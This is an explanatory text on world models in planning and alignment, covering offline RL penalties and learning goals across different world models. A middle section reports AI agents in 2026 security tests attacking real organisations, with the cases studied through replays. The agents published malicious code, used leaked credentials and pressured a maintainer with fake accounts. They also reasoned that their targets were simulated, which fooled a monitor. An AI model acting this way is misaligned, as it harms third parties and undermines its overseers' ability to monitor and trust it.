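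This matters most when the agent learns only from recorded data and can't test its estimates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes such a method, NEUBAY, which ends a rollout when its models disagree too much about the next step. The researchers tested it on 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earns 0 and an expert earns 100. When rollouts continued until disagreement exceeded anything in the recorded data, they often ran for hundreds of steps, and the average score was 80. With a stricter limit, which 10% of the recorded data exceeded, the average fell to 22.5. Agents with shorter rollouts greatly overestimated how well they would do.

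### Caring less about the distant future

A designer can instead shorten the planning horizon by giving the planner a lower discount factor than the task's. The safe horizon guards against a model's worst error, while *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies the ordinary errors that come from having little data.

Suppose there are ten states with two actions in each. There are then 1,024 policies that always take the same action in a given state. If the agent knows the rewards and its discount factor is 0, only one of these policies can be best (barring ties), whatever the transition model. As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 of them could each be best under some transition model. With so many candidates, the planner can more easily pick one that fits chance patterns in a small sample. The courier's separate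 estimates for each weekday have the same problem.

Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the value that the planner loses. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor used for planning, $\gamma_{\text{true}}$ the real one, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each state, and $N_\gamma$ the number of policies that could be best. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no more than

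$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,N_\gamma}{\alpha}}$$

The first term is the loss from planning short-sightedly, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches the true discount factor. The second is the loss from relying on a poor model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The best $\gamma$ is usually an intermediate value that moves towards the true discount factor as data accumulate. Experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments showed the same pattern.

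Discounting the future more heavily is dangerous because it also makes the planner give less weight to late harms. A loss of 100 that arrives after 50 steps counts as about 60 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.5 at 0.9. An agent using 0.9 would accept that loss for an immediate gain of 1.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Of these horizons, only NEUBAY's depends on knowing where the model is weak. NEUBAY uses an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of the models' uncertainty.

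The NEUBAY paper illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines, where all the recorded plays are on the first. The trained models gave similar estimates for the first machine but disagreed about ten times as much on the second.

Ensembles take more computation, and small ones are less reliable. On the robot datasets, NEUBAY's average score was 80 with 100 models, 72 with 20 and 66 with five. Some current systems use ensembles more narrowly. TD-MPC, the method described in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), uses one model to predict what happens next and an ensemble only to estimate value.

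Models can also agree and all be wrong. Twenty couriers who hear about a bridge only from colleagues who crossed it will all be confident that it is usually open. Disagreement among models is a better sign of too little data than of a bias they share or a cause they all leave out.

### Penalising uncertain plans

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned uncertainty into a cost. Their method subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

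$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then plans as usual with the reduced rewards.

Suppose a courier can take the familiar tunnel or a new ferry and has five models of the journey. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the five predictions, with $\lambda = 1$.

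| Route | Five predicted times (min) | Average | Standard deviation | Average plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ferry | 6, 10, 12, 14, 18 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Without the penalty, the courier takes the ferry. With it, the courier takes the tunnel. The choice changes when $\lambda$ passes 0.75.

Yu and colleagues proved that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's real value is at least as high as its value in the penalised model. Because the true error is unknown in practice, their method sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

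Training with a penalty can still work well. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. A policy trained in the model scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. On a hopping task whose data included expert runs, however, the penalised policy scored 24, the unpenalised one 56, and simple imitation of the recorded actions 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that the method often falls short of expert level when the data contain expert behaviour.

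*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined run moves to a halt state, where it stays and keeps collecting a large negative reward. A plan therefore cannot pass briefly through uncertain states, as it can under Yu and colleagues' softer penalty.

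Kidambi and colleagues compared this with planning in a learned model without safeguards. On three of four simulated robots, the unguarded policy improved at first but got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, while the guarded one kept improving. The guarded model never predicted much more reward than the policy earned. But the results depended on the data. On the hopping robot, the method scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from random behaviour. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from recordings can reliably make up for missing data about what the best policy does.

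Engineers still use these penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts Yu and colleagues' method for real robots. But the right strength is hard to choose. When the NEUBAY researchers added penalties to their own method, weak ones left the average score near 80 and the strongest reduced it to 57. But on one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Researchers commonly choose such settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a hospital or factory may not be able to allow.

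### Planning for the worst model

A planner can also choose the policy that does best under whichever model is worst for it. For a set of models $M$, this means finding

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in M} V_\pi^m$$

where $V_\pi^m$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is true. Researchers call such a problem a robust Markov decision process. In the worst of the five models, the ferry takes 18 minutes and the tunnel 15, so the robust courier takes the tunnel. A penalty for uncertainty works like a softer version of this rule.

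The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another soft version. Their decision-maker has a preferred model $m_0$ and imagines an opponent who may replace it with a worse one, at a price that rises with the difference between the two:

$$\max_\pi \min_m \left[\, V_\pi^m + \theta\, D(m \,\|\, m_0) \,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When $\theta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the model is too large for the opponent, and the decision-maker trusts $m_0$. When $\theta$ is small, the decision-maker prepares for much worse models.

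The strict rule gives up average performance for protection, and a single extreme model can determine the choice. Suppose the courier adds a sixth model in which the tunnel takes 20 minutes and the ferry 12. The tunnel's worst case is now 20 minutes and the ferry's is still 18, so the courier switches to the ferry, although the other five models haven't changed. But if the set of models is too narrow, it may not include anything as bad as what really happens.

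### Accepting a good enough plan

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Planners that use learned world models usually look for the best option. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how they simulate many action sequences and execute the one with the best predicted score.

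Satisficing can help when a model makes rare but very large mistakes. With the model that hugely overrates one plan in a thousand, the highest-rated of 10,000 plans was no better on average than a random one. The table shows the results of satisficing instead, where the planner examines plans in random order and accepts the first whose estimate exceeds a standard. Standards and values are in standard deviations of true value, and the average plan is worth 0.

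| Standard | Plans examined on average | Chance that the accepted plan is badly overrated | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 426 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 969 | 97% | 0.1 |

A standard of 2 works well because, among the plans that meet it, good ones are much more common than the model's mistakes. At 4, almost all the plans that pass are mistakes. The planner therefore has to know roughly what is achievable and how often its model goes badly wrong. Satisficing also gives up value when the model is accurate, and it doesn't help with errors that affect ordinary plans as much as exceptional ones.

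### Recovering from failed attempts

People facing an unfamiliar task often have to act, fail and try something else. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on coloured grids. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The researchers compared 144 games that people completed with 119 that language models completed. The models used harnesses, which are programs that provide memory, help build a model of the game or test hypotheses.

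Liu and colleagues counted a failed attempt when a player tried and failed to reach an explicit goal or subgoal. They identified these from the game's code, what happened on the screen, and what the player said or wrote. An attempt counted as recovered if the player later dealt with the mistaken plan. In one game, a person planned to position an orange object and then a yellow one, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The person then worked out a new sequence that placed both.

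The researchers counted false beliefs about the rules and slips in entering a move separately.

| Kind of error | People: corrected or recovered | Language models: corrected or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| False beliefs about the rules | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Slips in entering a move | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Both groups had about seven failed attempts per game, and their recovery rates look similar. But the sample includes only completed games, so the players must have got past every failure that blocked their progress. It leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, as well as the models' unsuccessful runs. This selection raises both rates, perhaps by different amounts.

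The evidence also differs between the groups, because people don't say everything they think, while the models state many beliefs explicitly in their notes and code. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why they found 593 false beliefs in the models' records and only 15 in people's. It could also affect the count of failed attempts, since an observer can't tell that an attempt has failed without knowing its goal. The researchers did not give the models equal computing budgets, and they call their comparisons descriptive. They checked samples of some other labels by hand but report no such check for failures and recoveries.

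The study shows that both people and current language models can recover from most failures in games they go on to win. Sometimes they needed a new plan, and sometimes they first had to correct their model of the game. One person thought a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough.

### When caution prevents correction

Players of these games could restart a level, so a failed attempt did little harm. Trial and error works only if the agent survives its mistakes. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent for video games with a limited number of lives. Before acting, the agent simulates the next three steps ten times and looks for a new plan if it predicts a death. But it can predict only the dangers in its model, so this check will miss an object that the model wrongly represents as harmless.

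Advice can supply information that a planner's model lacks. In Colas and colleagues' experiments, written advice from earlier players reduced risky actions and sped up learning for both people and the agent. However, someone usually has to encounter a danger before they can warn others.

The agent also keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and gives extra value to actions whose results they predict differently, because it will learn the most from them. Penalty methods discourage the same actions. With the two slot machines, a strong enough penalty makes an agent play the familiar machine forever, even if the other pays far more. NEUBAY has no penalty, so it tries the unfamiliar machine briefly and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent when the unfamiliar machine is worse.

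The courier who avoids the ferry is stuck in the same way. If the five models are equally likely to be right and the crossing always takes the same time, one trip would show which model is correct and waste three minutes at most. The courier could then take the faster route every day, averaging 11.4 minutes instead of 15. But a courier who never takes the ferry gets no new data, so the models' predictions still differ and the penalty remains.

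This calculation assumes that the ferry is safe. The penalty depends on how much the predicted crossing times differ, so if all five models leave out the chance of sinking, the penalty does not account for it. The courier needs other evidence to decide whether the experiment is worth the risk.

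## What happens when a language-model agent is wrong about its situation?

An agent built on a language model can be wrong about its whole situation, for example by mistaking a real company for part of an exercise. Such an agent reads its instructions and the results of its earlier actions, usually writes out some reasoning, and then acts, for example by issuing a command or clicking. In 2026, several of these agents attacked real organisations during security tests, and some wrote during the attacks that their targets were simulated. To judge whether a faulty world model caused the attacks, we need to know whether the agents believed the targets were simulated, and whether they would have stopped if they had known the truth.

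### Where the world model is

Most language-model agents have no separate transition model to inspect. Some of their information about the world is implicit in their activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recover facts from these numbers, such as an agent's position in a maze. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, cite several studies in which probes recovered such facts. They add that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it.

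An agent can also write out its predictions. A prediction such as "This site will ask for a phone number" is a small piece of a transition model, and a person can check it. Written text also serves as the agent's memory. When the history of a task grows too long for the model to take in, a process called compaction replaces it with a summary. Any error in the summary becomes part of the agent's picture of its situation.

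Engineers can also train a separate model to simulate the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents two such models. Each takes the interaction so far and the agent's next action, and generates the text that the environment would return, such as a terminal's output after a command or a phone's checkout screen after a tap on "Buy Now". The team trained the models on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android apps.

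Other agents can then practise inside the simulator. Engineers can use it to simulate rare problems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation, and agents can try actions that couldn't be undone on a real system. The Qwen team found that practice in the simulator led to larger gains than training in real environments alone. Training a single model first to predict environments and then to act in them also improved its results on seven agent benchmarks.

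These predictions are about what happens next, not about the present state, such as whether a terminal belongs to a practice system or to a stranger's company. A good enough simulator returns the same text as the real system, so this is another case of perceptual aliasing, in which one observation fits two situations that call for different actions.

### Holding a true belief without acting on it

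An agent may also represent its situation correctly and still choose badly. Okcu and colleagues looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open language model, as it moved through a maze drawn in text characters, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps over 200 attempts, it saw the whole 9-by-9 grid, wrote some reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers also made it choose at each step before it had reasoned.

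Probes gave an estimate, $q$, of the agent's belief about its position, the key and the door. The researchers then used the agent's moves to infer how much it valued each state, $g$. The belief–action gap for an action $a$ is

$$R(a) = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. In words, the gap is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, judged by the agent's own belief and values.

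Suppose a courier thinks the bridge is open half the time, and so expects the trip to take 20 minutes by bridge and 15 by tunnel. If the courier takes the bridge anyway, the gap between the expected times of the chosen route and the best route is five minutes. If a second courier takes the bridge, wrongly believing it is open 95% of the time, the gap is zero, because the bridge is the best choice given that belief. Knowing in advance whether the bridge was open would save the first courier an average of 2.5 minutes beyond the five saved by taking the tunnel. This additional saving is the value of perfect information. The table gives the language model's gap and value of perfect information, averaged over all steps, in arbitrary units.

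| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to its beliefs and values, but it didn't make the agent's position easier to read from its activations. In states that the probes had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterward. On the 2,465 steps where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, the gap between the agent's moves and its beliefs and values shrank from 0.514 to 0.288 but did not close. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked.

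The inferred values are the weak point of this measurement. They predicted only 45% of the moves the researchers had left out of the fitting, and 29% for moves made before reasoning, when guessing would get 25%. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better fit. Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

They also tested how much the written reasoning affects the choice. When they gave the agent reasoning from a different decision and forced an answer, its move followed that reasoning, while editing its activations had much less effect. But in 1,276 decisions that they followed more closely, the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so the rest may only have justified that move.

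### Instructions that were false

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional organisation's system and find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

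Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprise seven runs, because one incident covers four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

The models described their situations differently. Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one and recognised that it was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it could no longer reach its original target, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It then treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise too. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into outside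 systems, but stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to enter a live database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. In September it revised that view and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

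To test Mythos 5 and the internal research model for bias, the researchers showed outputs from each model's incident to new copies of that model, one at a time and without the history. Copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement of this kind. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was considering whether the system was real. Both models could recognise the evidence in isolation, but they interpreted it differently during the task.

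Their instructions excuse some of this. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of a real internet is twice as likely to appear if the internet is real as if it is simulated. Seven independent signs would raise the probability that it is real from 1% to 56%. But the signs are not independent if the alternative is a perfect replica, because a replica would produce all of them, so no website or security certificate could be evidence against the simulation.

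Experience doesn't easily correct an agent's false belief that it is in a simulation. The language models that completed ARC-AGI-3 puzzles corrected about three-quarters of their false beliefs about the rules, but in a puzzle, a false belief about the rules tends to make a move fail. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation didn't stop any of its actions from working.

### False belief or indifference to the truth

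An agent that can't rule out a real target has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company costs 100. If $p$ is the probability that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile only when

$$(1-p)\times 1 > p \times 100$$

which means that $p$ must be below 1/101, or about 1%. At one point, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. In similar exchanges, where it had first admitted some chance of real harm, it went on to claim that there was none 56% of the time, and it stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. In many of these exchanges, the model seems to have fitted its estimate to its plan.

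The model's words aren't enough to tell whether it had a faulty estimate or a wrong goal, since a sincere mistake and an excuse may read the same. An observer could test the courier by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the courier changed roads. Researchers can do this with a language model by going back to an earlier point in the transcript, adding a fact and letting the model continue many times. They also have to check that the model accepted the fact, because if it attacks out of disbelief, the test doesn't show what it would do if it believed the new information.

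The table gives the results of Anthropic's replays. The shares aren't comparable across models because the researchers counted different actions over different numbers of turns.

| Model | What the researchers added | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
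| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

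Opus 4.7 comes closest to an ordinary world-model error. It already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but information about permission did. It was also careless, questioning its permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

The internal research model also acted on its belief, since it always stopped when its reasoning began with the truth. It seldom recognized the truth by itself, and in replays of its tests of the internet, it concluded 75% of the time that everything was simulated. Pressure to finish the task may have contributed. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model quit without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

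The signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. The plain statement did stop it from using its original route. In 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, which an agent indifferent to the truth would have no reason to do. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any uncertainty about whether the target was real as permission to continue.

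A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

### The UK replay

A second set of attacks occurred in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that agents had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that this time the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.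 Cyber Daily reports that the institute had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

UK AISI was at first uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real people, according to a technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

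The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the compaction summary from which it would continue. They first replaced the summary's misleading words, such as "persona" for real people, and then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the exercise.

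With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The summary contained the facts, and the model could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, so a lack of information can't explain this result. Similarly, the agent in the maze could report that a wall was in its way and still walk into it.

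The result is less encouraging than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement was enough to stop the original attack. One possible reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the last output before the model acted, while the UK clarifications were in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. Mythos 5 also had 50 turns to return to the attack, compared with five in Anthropic's replays. Neither group tested whether these differences explain the results.

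Even so, an answer from a separate copy shows what the model can conclude, but not necessarily what it concludes while working. Mythos 5 may have reasoned its way back to a false belief each time. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence for this. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every one favoured the answer "simulated", whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured "real". The most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects have one too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allow a model to finish its task, though they say their evidence for that cause is indirect. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training data and didn't find a single one.

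If that explanation is right, the model holds its false belief partly because accepting the truth would end the task. Giving it more facts then helps less than it would with an honest mistake, since the model can find a reason to dismiss each one. Such reasoning can also mislead people and programs that monitor the agent. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-library incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

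### Other models and the problem of testing them

Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. In the UK replays, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

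Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When they held back, most of the newer models mainly wrote that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

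All these replays and exercises were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was right. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for a similar reason. In Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. Each time a model took such an action, it had first written that at least part of the situation was fake. These rates may therefore overstate how often the models would take such actions against targets they believed were real.

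A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the UK study, never continued the attack in the replays or delivered malicious code in the new exercises. But the newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended), whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are more careful with real people or better at recognising a test.

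## Can a goal be carried from one world model to another?

Correcting an agent's world model can leave its goal without a clear meaning. Suppose a dispatcher tells a robot courier to stay out of congested zones. The robot's map divides the city into zones and marks each one as congested or clear. Engineers then replace it with a map that predicts journey times far more accurately. The new map gives the speed of traffic on every street at every minute, but it has no zones, so the dispatcher's instruction no longer matches anything in it. The robot could avoid every street that used to lie in a congested zone, or only the streets that are slow right now. The new map can't show which the dispatcher wants.

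A similar difficulty arises between two agents. An AI trying to help a person may not share the person's world model, and to learn the person's goal by watching them, it has to guess what they believed when they acted.

### Replacing the model under a goal

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the robot's predicament an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

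The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing to the agent under any model. But they care about the room's temperature rather than the thermometer's reading, and an agent whose goal is a certain reading might tamper with the thermometer.

de Blanc instead translates the goal. A map $\phi$ gives, for each state $s'$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $s$ of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

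$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for translations that preserve predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should produce the same sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both translations to minimize the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

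de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The second column of the table gives the best translation from ten searches. The third column gives the values for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end, and the last applies the same translation to a different goal.

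| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over unchanged. With the second, the agent goes to cell 4, which is right if the programmer wanted it next to the right-hand end. If the programmer wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, it should stop at cell 3. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old corridor, so the programmer never had to choose between them, and matching the two models' predictions can't determine which one the agent should follow.

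de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

### Valuing things that may not exist

People's goals also depend on their models. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe. They want a smiling friend to be happy, and the smile is only evidence of that. They also care about strangers they will never meet, so their behaviour and observations can't fully reveal what they value.

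In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that is inferred rather than observed directly. Some latent variables correspond to real patterns. An AI with a very different world model could still discover trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. But a person may also want the ghosts of their ancestors to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

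Wentworth presents this as a dilemma. If the AI plans with the person's model, it may make wrong predictions, but the AI's own model may not contain the things the person values.

Asking the person to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the dilemma. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world has a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as highly as a peaceful world. They rank a world low only when mass graves appear in the news. The AI may conclude that they want genocides kept quiet. If the AI asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the results, and some actions may not fit their world model at all. Wentworth's example of such an action is genetic engineering, explained to someone from before modern science.

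### Two ways to answer a question

An AI that answers a person's questions needs some way to connect its world model to the person's. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has analysed how training might produce the wrong connection. Suppose the person asks whether there is a cat in a room that they can see only through a camera. The designers intend the AI to use its own model to work out what is happening in the room, translate that into the person's model, and answer from there. The AI might instead predict what the camera will show and answer with what the person would conclude from it.

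| In the room | On the camera | Answer by translation | Answer by predicting the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | A cat | Yes | Yes |
| No cat | An empty room | No | No |
| No cat, and someone has hacked the camera | A cat | No | Yes |

The methods differ only when the person's observations are misleading. If the people who train the AI are also misled, they will reward the wrong answer.

Christiano worries that training may favour predicting the person, because this needs only the two models. The intended method also needs a translation between them, which could be complicated, though Christiano isn't confident in this argument because the translation may be simple. More sensors would make it harder to fool the person. But if an AI designs the sensors, the person has to trust the AI to explain what the readings mean.

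Even a correct translation can leave out something important. If the AI's model contains bacteria and the person's doesn't, the translation omits them, and the person sees only that people fall ill unpredictably. In a more extreme case, the AI plans to build tiny machines that will eventually control events. The person's model doesn't include such machines, so in the translation people still appear to be in charge. If the person asks whether they are in control, an AI that translates faithfully will say yes.

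Christiano at first considered this a severe problem but later decided it was probably manageable, because things that people can't represent matter only through effects that people can represent. Suppose the machines slightly alter a person's brain activity so that the person chooses to make more paperclips. The person may never understand the machines, but can understand that seemingly random events in their brain all favour paperclips. If the AI chose the plan for its long-term results, it must be able to reason about those results, and it could translate that reasoning too. This reply works only if the AI reports such patterns honestly. It also doesn't cover effects that the AI failed to predict, though those are ordinary model errors rather than failures of translation.

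### Not noticing and not minding

An AI can also try to learn a person's goal from their behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The AI looks for a reward function that would explain the person's actions, so it needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means people know how the world works and choose better actions more often than worse ones.

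This assumption leads to mistakes when people leave things out of their plans. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes the person has noticed the lane may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

Suppose an observer sees a courier with a wedding cake drive over a pothole. Of all couriers with cakes, 90% mind potholes and steer around any they see, but each has a 30% chance of failing to notice a given pothole. The other 10% don't mind potholes and drive straight over them. So 27% of couriers hit the pothole because they didn't notice it, and 10% because they don't mind. The chance that this courier minds is therefore $27/37$, or about 73%. An observer who assumes that every courier sees every pothole would conclude that this one doesn't mind.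 Watching the same courier pass a pothole marked with a bright cone would help show which explanation is right.

Rane and colleagues tested this kind of joint inference about what a person wants and what they have noticed. In their simulated mazes, a traveller prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but doesn't realise that some blocks have openings. Without using the openings, the traveller can reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, so they go to the yellow goal in the other two. An algorithm that assumed the traveller knew about the openings inferred with high confidence that they preferred yellow, while one that also considered that the traveller might not know correctly inferred a preference for pink.

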